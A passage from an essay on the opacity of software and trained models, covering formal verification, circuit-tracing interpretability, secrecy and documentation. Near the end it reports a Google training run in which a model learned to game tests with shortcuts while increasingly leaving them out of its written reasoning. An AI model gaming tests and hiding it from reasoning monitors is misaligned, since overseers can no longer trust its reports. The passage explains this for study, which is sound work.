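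A shorter text is not necessarily clearer. Sernau and his colleagues also released an edition for human readers, which has about 300,000 lines and is four times as long as the compact one. A working guide that Rubinstein wrote with AI help had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

People had good grounds to accept the theorem before they understood the proof. On the day of the release, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that every file compiled and that two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) points out that such checks show that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof.

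The outline became clear before the details. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and summarises it in three steps. Arithmetic gives an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. Analysis turns this limit into a region that cannot contain any of the points the hypothesis is about. A symmetry then forces those points onto a single line. A reader of this summary has something like a coarse form of Creel's functional transparency, without knowing how the code carries out any of the steps.

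The length of a proof in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, is a poor guide to whether people can understand the argument. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed with Richard Taylor in the 1990s, took 129 pages, and specialists have long understood it. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 13 million lines when it produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

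### Certainty about one property

A person who has only one question about a long program may not need a shorter program. Formal verification can answer such a question. A programmer states a property precisely, then proves that the code always has it. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, the proof covers even odd cases that nobody thought to test.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries. They show that each program, given any input under 64 megabytes, will finish normally, without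 a crash or a memory error, on a modelled computer with a fixed amount of memory.

An input of that size has about 500 million bits, each either on or off, so there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, too many to try. A proof can cover them all because it reasons about what they have in common. Suppose a program copies its input, one byte at a time, into a block of memory of the same length. A counter starts at zero and goes up by one after each byte, and the copying stops when the counter reaches the length of the input. The program therefore never writes outside the block, whatever the bytes are. Real programs need many such arguments, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions at roughly 600,000 lines.

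Nobody has to read those lines, because a separate program checks them. A developer who wants to know whether a malicious file could crash one of these programs has to understand the property and have grounds to trust the checker and the model of the computer. They can then be certain of the answer without understanding the program as a whole.

Brooks had dismissed the idea that formal methods would bring large gains, and verification did remain slow and expensive for decades. Anthropic says this project took a few weeks.

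EconoTimes notes that the proofs do not show that the libraries have no other bugs, and a program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. Ruling out wrong answers takes a different proof, such as the one OpenNET mentions, in which Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows its published specification. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that software described this way can still have bugs.

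Some of those bugs arise when the program runs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes testing another verified version of zlib with many automatically generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needs to run.

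## Complexity as a source of opacity in trained models

When a payslip is wrong, someone can usually find the responsible line of code and ask the programmer who wrote it what it is for. Even if the programmer left years ago, the line probably contains a name like "pension_deduction", so a stranger can guess its purpose.

A trained model has almost no lines like that. If training sets a parameter to 0.0173, nobody chose that number or knows what it is for. An article on Neuronpedia, a website with tools for studying the inside of language models, compares such models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also "emerge without being intentionally programmed". A biologist has no designer to ask what an organ does and has to find out by experiment.

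In *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, Lo (2022) argues that the opacity of trained models changes who has an advantage in understanding a system. Most people can't read ordinary code, but experts can, because even a tangled program consists of statements that a person wrote to express an idea. With a trained model, the data scientists who trained it can't read the parameters any better than an outsider can. Their advantage is knowing how the company collected the data, which type of model it chose, and how it set the model up. Lo concludes that outside auditors with access to the training process would know roughly as much as the company's own staff. If the law required such audits, the spread of trained models could even make companies easier to check.

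How well outsiders can understand a trained model depends heavily on audits. Even an expert learns almost nothing from reading the parameters, so experiments matter a lot. The company can experiment on the model because it has the parameters, the data and the computers, but without audits, outsiders may have none of these.

### Sixty-three years of arithmetic

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer typically uses every parameter once, multiplying it by another number and adding the result to a running total. A model with one billion parameters therefore needs about two billion steps of arithmetic per token. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a person doing one step per second without sleeping would need about 63 years to produce one token.

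One billion parameters is also small. Lo mentions GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. The same calculation gives about 11,000 years per token for that model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". Suppose a one-billion-parameter model gave the same answer and a person spent 63 years working through the arithmetic. They could confirm that the computer had made no mistakes and that "Austin" had the highest score, but they would probably still not know whether the calculation had included a step that identified the state as Texas or whether training had stored a similar sentence. They would have to redo the arithmetic if the text named Oakland instead of Dallas.

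The problem is not that parameters are unreadable in principle. Here is a complete network that sounds an alarm when exactly one of two switches is on. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for on and 0 for off, and max(0, …) means that a negative result becomes zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
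| On | Off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Off | On | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On | On | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron, h₁, counts the switches that are on. The second, h₂, is 1 only when both are on, and the output then subtracts 2 to cancel the count. Anyone who has followed this can explain every output and predict that changing the −2 to −1 would make the alarm also sound when both switches were on.

Each neuron here does one job, which makes the network easier to understand. In large language models, a single neuron typically does many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the commonly suspected reason, that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over many of them.

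The value of a single parameter is also partly arbitrary. Swapping h₁ and h₂, along with the numbers attached to them, would not change how the alarm works. A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings. A parameter's effect depends on the others, so a person who looks at them one at a time learns very little.

Lo describes an intermediate case, a network of about a hundred neurons that recognises handwritten digits. A data scientist might look at the numbers and suppose that one neuron responds to a slanted stroke and another to a straight one. Lo calls these "educated guesses", but someone could test them.

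### What was learned, and how

"Why did the model answer Austin?" may be a question about the finished model or about how training produced it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) separates the two questions and cites earlier work by Florian Boge and Anders Søgaard, who each made a similar but slightly different distinction.

| Term | What people do not know | Where it comes from |
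|---|---|---|
| How-opacity (Boge) | How the network changes in response to data | The complexity of the learning process |
| What-opacity (Boge) | What the network picked up from the data | Training finds useful patterns that nobody specified |
| Training-opacity (Søgaard) | How the parameters resulted from the training data | Training in small batches, where the order matters |
| Inference-opacity (Søgaard) | Why a given input leads to a given output | Size |

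Boge argues that researchers can reduce what-opacity without reducing how-opacity. In one of his examples, from particle physics, Chang and colleagues trained networks to pick out signs of a hypothetical new particle in simulated collisions. They then adjusted the data so that one physical quantity, such as the particle's mass, no longer helped to separate the signal from the background, and measured how much worse the networks did. For one version of the particle, removing the mass was enough to reduce the networks to guessing. For another, the researchers also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off. They learned what the networks relied on without studying the training or reading any parameters.

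The physicists knew which quantities to try because they had simulated the particle themselves. Boge worries about real discoveries, where a network may find a pattern that nobody yet has a concept for. Chang and colleagues' method works only for quantities that somebody thinks to remove.

Søgaard asks which property of neural networks makes them opaque. He tests each candidate by adding it to a model that people agree is transparent, such as a small decision tree, and seeing whether the result is still understandable. He rules out non-linearity because decision trees are already non-linear, and continuous numbers because a rule like "taller than six feet and older than fifteen" is clear. He also rules out the lack of agreed meanings for a network's inner variables, since people cope well with a few such variables. But no one could understand a tree with a million branches. He concludes that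 size is enough to produce inference-opacity, and adds that he has found no small model that is opaque in this way.

Size alone seems enough to stop a person from surveying a whole model, but large models differ in which questions about them are hard to answer. In a simple spam filter, each of a million words might change an email's score by a fixed amount. Nobody can keep the whole filter in mind, but anyone can find out what deleting the word "lottery" would do by looking up one number. In a large network, a word's effect depends on the words around it and on thousands of neurons, so no single number gives the answer. As with the thirty payroll settings, interactions make even a question about one part hard to answer.

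Søgaard attributes training-opacity to incremental training, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of examples, so a different order of batches can lead to different parameters. Even a network with two parameters is opaque in this sense if nobody recorded the order. This part of the opacity is accidental, because engineers can remove it by recording the order and the starting values and replaying the run. However, a replay still produces a long series of tiny adjustments with no summary of them.

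Søgaard also argues that the two kinds are independent. Training starts from random parameters, and there is a tiny but non-zero chance that these already match the parameters of some fully trained network. The two networks would be identical, and so equally hard to understand, even though one had never been trained.

### Is training like the weather?

Stein and Raidl think that learning opacity, a lack of understanding of how a network's parameters develop during training, may be partly irreducible. It includes surprises such as "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its examples suddenly starts to do well on new ones. They compare training to complex natural systems, such as the atmosphere or an ecosystem, and find three shared properties.

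The first is sensitive dependence on starting conditions. Biologists use the rule

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

as a simple model of a population that changes from one generation to the next, where x lies between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.51, the population after ten generations is about 0.530. Starting from 0.52, it is about 0.996. Since nobody can count a wild population exactly, nobody can use such a rule to predict it for long.

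Stein and Raidl cite experiments on methods for drawing a neural network's random starting parameters. In Glorot and Bengio's experiments, the choice of method changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12%. In experiments by He and colleagues, a network learned with one method but not with another that differed in a single number.

This is a looser sense of "sensitive" than in the population example. The results of these experiments depend on the recipe for drawing the starting values rather than on the exact values, and Stein and Raidl acknowledge that whether training counts as sensitive depends on what counts as a small change. The sensitivity in the experiment by He and colleagues also has a fairly simple explanation. Their neurons output zero for negative inputs. Unless the starting parameters are large enough to compensate, this halves the strength of the signal (its mean square)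 at each layer on average, leaving about a billionth of it after thirty layers. People worked out this cause, and He and colleagues chose their recipe to prevent the loss.

Feedback, the second property, is certainly present. In an ecosystem, the number of prey limits how often predators succeed, and their success changes the number of prey. In training, the update for a parameter w is

new w = old w − ε × (slope of the error with respect to w),

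where ε is a small step size, and the slope depends on the current values of the other parameters, which are changing too. Take a model that multiplies two parameters, a and b, and is supposed to output 1. With the squared error (ab − 1)², the slope for a is 2b(ab − 1). If a and b are both 0.5 and ε is 0.1, then a increases by 0.075. If b is 0.1 instead, a increases by only 0.019, although neither a nor the desired output is any different.

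In nature, feedback like this often leaves scientists with equations they can't solve, so they use simulations instead, which are also opaque. Stein and Raidl argue that the difficulty is different in machine learning, where researchers can watch the real training run but have to generalise from repeated experiments. This carries the usual risks of biased design, misused statistics and results that others fail to reproduce.

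Even with feedback, though, theory can sometimes predict the result of training. In the two-parameter model, a² − b² hardly changes during training if the steps are small. Someone who knows this can predict that if a and b start at 0.5 and 0.1, they will end near 1.06 and 0.94, without following any of the steps. Feedback alone therefore doesn't rule out an equally simple solution for a realistic network, although nobody has one and there may not be one.

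The third property is sensitivity to context, which here means the training data and their order. Training is meant to make a model depend on its data, but an experiment by Koh and Liang shows a more troubling dependence. They changed one training image too slightly for people to notice, and the trained model then gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl use this experiment to show that experts cannot foresee the effects of data by looking at the data. That is true, but Koh and Liang could calculate the effect. They designed the change using estimates of how each training image influences the model's answers.

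The biggest difference from the weather, which Stein and Raidl stress, is that an engineer can know every starting parameter, every training example and the exact update rule, and can run the training again, whereas a forecaster can't measure every gust of wind. But engineers lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate roughly what a choice will do without running the calculation. They often have to guess a setting and adjust it by trial and error.

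Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of machine learning, not from limited access or limited minds. If they are right, learning opacity does not fit Humphreys's definition of essential opacity very well, because his definition refers to the nature of the knower. But a being that could do the calculation in its head could easily anticipate the result, so human limits do seem to be part of the explanation.

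Because removing these properties would change how the systems learn, they also infer that some of the opacity may be irreducible, and that reducing it in any way other than building interpretable models from the start "might be a pipe dream". This goes further than their evidence, because people's understanding of a process can improve while the process stays complex. They themselves suggest that researchers might find a coarser level of description at which training looks simpler. The argument also concerns how models learn, and whether anyone can understand the finished model is a separate question, as Søgaard's randomly drawn network shows.

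### Tracing a model's internal steps

The best evidence on that question comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained models. One prominent method is circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. It works roughly like this:

1. The researchers train a second network to imitate part of the first. It has many more units, called features, but only around a hundred are active at each token. They used up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because each one is rarely active, it often corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Texas".
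2. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
3. For one particular prompt, they substitute the features for the original neurons and add correction terms for whatever the imitation gets wrong, so that the output matches exactly.
4. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. If feature s has activity a and the connection from s to t has strength w, the contribution is a × w. The result is a network of arrows from the prompt to the answer, called an attribution graph.
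5. They delete the weakest parts of the graph and group similar features together. With the default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the features and other nodes, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.
6. They test the resulting story on the original model by suppressing or boosting features and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

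The graph for the Dallas prompt contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to lead to "Austin". It also contained a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, someone with practice can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two.

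When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, one set of features estimates the sum while another computes its last digit, using something like a table in which final digits of 6 and 9 give 5. No engineer designed this method, and it would have been hard to guess. In Boge's terms, researchers have at least partly removed a piece of what-opacity by finding it.

### What the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this share is hard to measure, and that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

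A second figure, 50%, is easy to confuse with this one. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often their imitation, running without corrections, chose the same next token as the original. Their largest imitation of a small research model did so on half of the test prompts, which they restricted to cases where the original was right but not very confident. This figure measures how well the imitation copies the original's answers, not the share of answers that anyone can explain.

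The most important thing missing from the graphs is probably attention, the mechanism that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The method takes the pattern of attention as given, so a graph can show that information moved but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model which of three years the Second World War ended in, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that B was marked as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right answer, which was the interesting part.

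Nobody can interpret the correction terms, which leaves another gap. When the model refused a scrambled-letter request for malicious software, these terms made up nearly everything in the graph over the scrambled words, and the researchers could not trace why it had refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though an answer can depend on one feature suppressing another.

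The imitation may even reach the right answer by a different route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings were known in advance. The kind of imitation network that Ameisen and colleagues use could replace a calculation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which gave the same outputs but hid the original steps. The usual training penalty for having many active features encouraged this. Preliminary evidence suggests that something similar happens in real language models. This error tends to hide intermediate steps, so it casts less doubt on the Texas step than on graphs that show no intermediate step. The California swap is also independent evidence for the Texas step.

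People also make mistakes when they label features. In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels against every possible sum, and they found that many of those based only on example texts were wrong. They expect labels for vaguer subjects, such as subtly different kinds of refusal, to be worse.

### A limit of people or a limit of tools

Research in 2026 has removed some of the obstacles. Grouping features by hand was slow, so Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do it instead. On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, their system found the intermediate step in 97. They then processed 1,000 graphs for ordinary Wikipedia text and had another model select those worth human review. The results suggest that the old limit came partly from the labour involved. But the researchers knew what to look for in the 100 prompts,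 so the 97 doesn't mean that the share of explainable behaviour has risen from a quarter to nearly everything.

*ADAG* (2026) automates the process from tracing to written descriptions. It traces the model's own neurons, so it does not need a second model trained to imitate the first. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends circuit tracing to models that generate images, but each graph explains one feature at one position and one generation step rather than a whole image.

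All this favours the view that the opacity is a limit of present tools. Lindsey and colleagues call their method a stepping stone and expect to replace it. Their method fails to explain attention, but another might not. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) defines opacity in a way that fits this view. It calls a process opaque when whoever has to decide cannot survey its steps in time. Under this definition, opacity is a matter of weighing the benefit of an output against the effort of checking it, and better tools reduce that effort.

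The case that this opacity is permanent is also strong. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was "massive complexity", even behind simple answers, and that a faithful description apparently needs an overwhelmingly large graph. After the deletions, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the diagrams that people read have been simplified further. If a model's behaviour follows no rule much shorter than the model itself, no short and complete explanation exists for any tool to provide.

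A larger imitation network captures more of the model, but it can also leave people with more pieces to put together. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all twelve. They found only narrower features that were each active in some of the prompts, and larger imitation networks tended to produce even narrower ones. Researchers are now trying to build imitation networks with both broad and narrow features, but it is not yet clear how much this will help.

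If understanding a large model means following every step of its arithmetic, its opacity is essential for any unaided person, and no discovery about features will change that. Much the same is probably true of a complete account of everything that contributed to an answer. For a narrower question, such as whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step in reaching its answer, the opacity was accidental, since researchers have removed it. Most questions people ask about trained models fall between these, and nobody has shown that people can't answer them.

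Koskinen requires that somebody be able to explain individual classifications on request. A method that works for about a quarter of prompts does not meet this requirement, so scientists who use a large model today are in much the position she describes, even if the opacity turns out to be temporary.

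## Opacity that comes from human choices

A lot of opacity results from people's decisions, often made for ordinary reasons such as protecting a product or meeting a deadline. This differs from the opacity of the steps a language model takes to get from Dallas to Austin, which no engineer decided to make hard to trace.

Most later lists of causes start from Jenna Burrell's three forms of opacity, which are secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity. Complexity includes both a system's size and the mismatch that can arise between how a trained model calculates and how people reason. Only the mismatch comes from the technology itself, and it leaves even an expert with full access unable to follow the calculation.

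Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, uses nearly the same categories and proposes a response to each. The response to complexity is to disclose as much as is still possible, and the response to a lack of training is to use experts who can interpret the system. When the cause is secrecy, someone should check whether the reasons for it are valid.

### Eight sources

Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, extend the list to eight sources in three groups.

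| Group | Source | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | Complexity | Quick fixes pile up in old code | Simplify the program, or explain only the relevant part |
| Architectural | Foreign representation | A classifier responds to patterns that mean nothing to people | Match the patterns to human concepts, or invent new concepts |
| Analytical | Missing skills or background knowledge | A loan applicant cannot read code | Education, or explanations suited to the audience |
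| Analytical | Missing tools | Nobody has a way to draw how a program's parts connect | Build the tool |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | An analysis needs too much computing time | Find more resources, or use a simpler model |
| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | A programmer relies on a colleague's work without being able to judge it | Work together, and build institutions that deserve trust |
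| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | Companies still run COBOL, a language from the 1950s, as its programmers retire | Reverse engineering, replacement, better documentation |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | A lender keeps its scoring formula secret | Laws, reverse engineering, open-source software, whistle-blowing |

Human choices also affect sources of opacity outside the "socio-technical" group. A tool may be missing because nobody would pay for it, and old code may be complex because programmers kept choosing quick fixes. Mann and colleagues accept that several sources fit more than one group.

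One way to diagnose an opaque system is to ask first whether someone is concealing it and, if not, whether the relevant experts understand it. If they do, laypeople probably lack skills, knowledge or tools. If they don't, the cause must be one that affects experts too, such as complexity or dependence on colleagues. This method works well for Facebook's user data, since the engineers had both access and training. It works less well for a secret system, because outsiders can't tell whether a secret formula is also complicated until someone discloses it.

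### Trade secrets and the fear of gaming

Secrecy is usually a choice made by the company that sells a system or the organisation that uses it. Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predictions. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using the tool. UnitedHealth resisted disclosure for years, until March 2026, when a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to produce policies, training materials and other internal documents.

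The most telling facts were about appeals and had little to do with the model's arithmetic. According to the lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but fewer than one in 500 patients who were refused care appealed. Out of 10,000 such patients, more than 9,980 would not appeal. The error rate among them was probably lower than nine in ten, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but even a rate of 20% would mean almost 2,000 wrongful denials.

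Companies defend trade secrecy by arguing that rivals could copy their work. Cofone accepts this argument for many consumer products but finds it weaker when public money pays for the system, or when the system makes regulated decisions about credit, jobs or insurance. The argument is even weaker as a reason to hide error rates, since a rival could not rebuild a model from them. Outsiders can sometimes get around secrecy without permission. Mann and colleagues cite attempts to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a German credit score, and COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

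The other common defence is that people who know the criteria will game them. Cofone replies that this defence holds only if people can change what the system measures, the change is easy, and it does not actually improve their case. A spam filter meets all three conditions. A spammer can easily delete the word "lottery", and doing so makes the email no more welcome, so it makes sense to hide the list of words. A credit score based on years of repayments is different, because someone who pays their bills for years to raise the score has become a better borrower.

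Many systems use both kinds of criteria, and a company could withhold those that people can easily fake and publish the rest. But the company usually knows better than any regulator which criteria are easy to fake.

### Records that nobody kept

Engineers and their managers decide how much to write down, often without thinking of it as a decision. Documentation takes time now and mostly benefits people who arrive later. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, wants organisations to record not only how the code works but also who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know the finished system does what they wanted.

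Kroll also wants engineers to make important decisions reproducible, and he calls it malpractice not to. Computers are deterministic, so even a program that uses random numbers can repeat a decision exactly if someone has stored the inputs, the version of the program and the number that started the random number generator.

When nobody has kept records, the resulting opacity can look permanent. For more than twenty years, this seemed true of a set of numbers in an American cryptographic standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the standard, for digital signatures, in 2000. It relies on elliptic curves, many of them given by equations of the form

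y² = x³ + ax + b.

A badly chosen curve could let an attacker forge signatures. To make the choice harder to rig, the standard derives b by hashing a number called a seed. Nobody can work backwards from a desired b to a seed that produces it. But a dishonest designer could still try seeds until one produced a weak curve, so users had a reason to ask where the seeds came from.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied them without explanation. Cook notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) that people had reason to be suspicious, because the agency planted a backdoor in a different standard.

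According to Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the usual story was that Jerry Solinas, who worked at the agency, had generated the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". When he tried to reconstruct them, he found he had forgotten the words. Solinas died in early 2023, and later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the original phrase.

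In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal Claude model without mentioning the joke. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, and there had been no joke. Someone had started the generator from the computer's clock, taken its output twenty bytes at a time, and tried each batch as a seed until one gave a valid curve.

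*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes rewriting this procedure and recovering the published seeds. For the curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd the program tried.

The answer also makes rigging much less plausible. A twenty-byte seed can take 2¹⁶⁰ values, but two years contain only about 63 million (roughly 2²⁶) seconds. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first sixteen usable curves that followed. That gives about a billion (2³⁰) options, so the agency could have hoped to find a flaw that affects one curve in a billion, but not a much rarer one. The rigging method that worried some cryptographers relied on 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many.

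This opacity, which people had thought permanent, was remedied only because the seeds still contained a trace of how the program made them. If the agency had rolled dice, there would have been no pattern to find. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and Valsorda has found no good explanation for why half were left out.

Most practitioners already trusted the curves because decades of attempts had failed to break them. In Valsorda's view, the missing record still did harm because the speculation weakened confidence in sound cryptography. A one-line note in 1997 would have prevented the speculation.

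### Interfaces and divided labour

Interface designers hide details on purpose, usually to help users. Few people who want to send a photo need to see how the app compresses it. This becomes a problem when a designer also hides something the user needs.

Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, give the example of a welfare agency whose software rejects applicants without explanation. An audit finds unclear language, missing documentation and no way to appeal. The agency then gives specific reasons, cites the rules and adds a way to appeal. The software is as complex as before, but applicants can now see, for example, that it counted the wrong income, and challenge the decision.

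Managers divide work among specialists. Mann and colleagues suggest that people may have to accept the resulting dependence as a necessary evil, since nobody has time to acquire every kind of expertise. An organisation can still choose whether to make someone responsible for how the parts work together. In the payroll program with thirty settings, one team might look after the pension deduction and another the exemption for low earners. Each team could explain its own code perfectly while nobody knew that the two settings together add £200 to someone's pay. The remedy is to make somebody responsible for testing the combination.

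### Updates that nobody announces

Unannounced updates can confuse experts as well as people scrolling through a video feed. *Update Opacity* takes its central term from the philosopher Joshua Hatherley, who applied it to cases where expert users cannot explain why a model's answer to the same input has changed.

Suppose a diagnostic model used to classify 90 out of 100 scans correctly and now classifies 93 correctly. The update may have corrected eight mistakes and introduced five new ones. A release note could accurately report higher accuracy, but a doctor who had learned to trust the model on those five kinds of scan would be worse off.

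Developers decide when to update a system and what to tell its users. Sometimes they do not record what changed. In other cases they record it in technical documents. Doctors have no time to open these in an emergency, and may find them too technical to be useful even when they do have time.

Announcing every change would bury the important ones, and stopping all updates would leave the model out of date as patients and equipment changed. *Update Opacity* therefore proposes that developers track how each update affects the system and notify each group of users when the effect passes the threshold at which it matters for their work. The European Union's AI Act already requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, but many smaller changes that don't meet that standard can still alter how much a user should rely on an output.

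Reporting thresholds seem better than no reporting, but someone has to set them. In the scan example, a threshold on overall accuracy would probably miss the problem. The developers would need to count the cases that went from right to wrong and report them separately for the kinds of scan each doctor sees.

### Choosing a method that is harder to read

Developers also choose what kind of model to build. Cynthia Rudin argues that a simple model can do about as well as a complex one. Where she is right, the complex model adds opacity for little benefit. Developers may still pick it out of habit, or because they expect it to be more accurate and never check. In many cases they could find out by building both and comparing them. If the complex model is much better, someone has to choose between accuracy and transparency, and it should be clear who made that choice.

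Developers face a similar choice with models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They can read this text to look for mistakes or cheating. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". A network of this kind generally passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so more of the calculation can happen without leaving any text to read.

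Developers can also make a model more opaque by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalized the model for gaming the score, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Suppose a solution earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses half a point if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. On a problem the model can't solve properly, using a shortcut earns 0.5 points if the reasoning mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't, while giving up earns nothing. Training then favours using shortcuts without mentioning them.

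Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that fit this pattern. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed a growing share of the shortcuts and might well have concluded that the model was cheating less.

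This was a small run that did not feed into any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. There is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning was the cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had removed that pressure. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

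Developers can easily remove the penalty before training. Afterwards, its effect is in the parameters, and they would probably have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy. People usually attribute this kind of opacity to complexity, but here it came from a human choice.

### Is inscrutability always a choice?

Kroll argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, and that people who call software a black box are blaming a tool for its owners' decisions.

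Kroll starts from the fact that people build every system for some purpose. Before they use it, they decide that it is good enough, so they must have some grounds for thinking so, and other people can examine those grounds. If the people affected by the system can't find out anything about it, that is because its owners have the power to refuse or haven't done the necessary work. Kroll doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, since aircraft systems are also complex and still come with strong guarantees of safety.

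Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without following its mechanism. "Intensional" understanding comes from its design, including its goals and its designers' trade-offs. "Extensional" understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects. An advertising company may struggle to say why one person saw a particular advert, which Kroll considers the result of a design choice, but it measures clicks and revenue carefully enough to keep investing in the system.

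Trained models are the hard case for this view. Kroll imagines a lender's model that learns to favour well-dressed applicants, because they tend to earn more. Nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so he thinks reviewers should reject the model. They can do this easily if "quality of clothing" is a column in the data. If the model instead receives a photograph from an identity check, the design documents would show that it uses the photograph, but not that it has learned to judge the applicant's clothes.

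Reviewers could discover this by editing the clothes in a few hundred photographs and checking whether the scores changed. But they would have to think of clothes first, just as the physicists had to think of mass before they could test whether their networks relied on it. Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand, and that understanding them may take careful experiments, yet he calls the barrier "illusory". It seems more accurate to say that the lender chose to use the model, and that the difficulty of finding out what it learned is real.

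Google's training run supports Kroll's case for measuring a system better than it supports the case for documenting the designers' intentions. The designers did not intend to penalise the reasoning, so a document describing their intentions would have been misleading. Measuring the solutions as well as the text exposed the problem.

The aircraft comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a guarantee that a plane will respond to its controls covers only one property, like a proof that a program will not crash. Such a guarantee may be all a passenger needs, but a scientist who wants to know why a classifier sorted an image as it did would need more.

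Kroll's argument about responsibility is stronger. A company that cannot explain its model can still explain why it thought the model was good enough to use, and the fact that nobody understands the model is a poor excuse for not doing so.

### Reducing opacity and managing the rest

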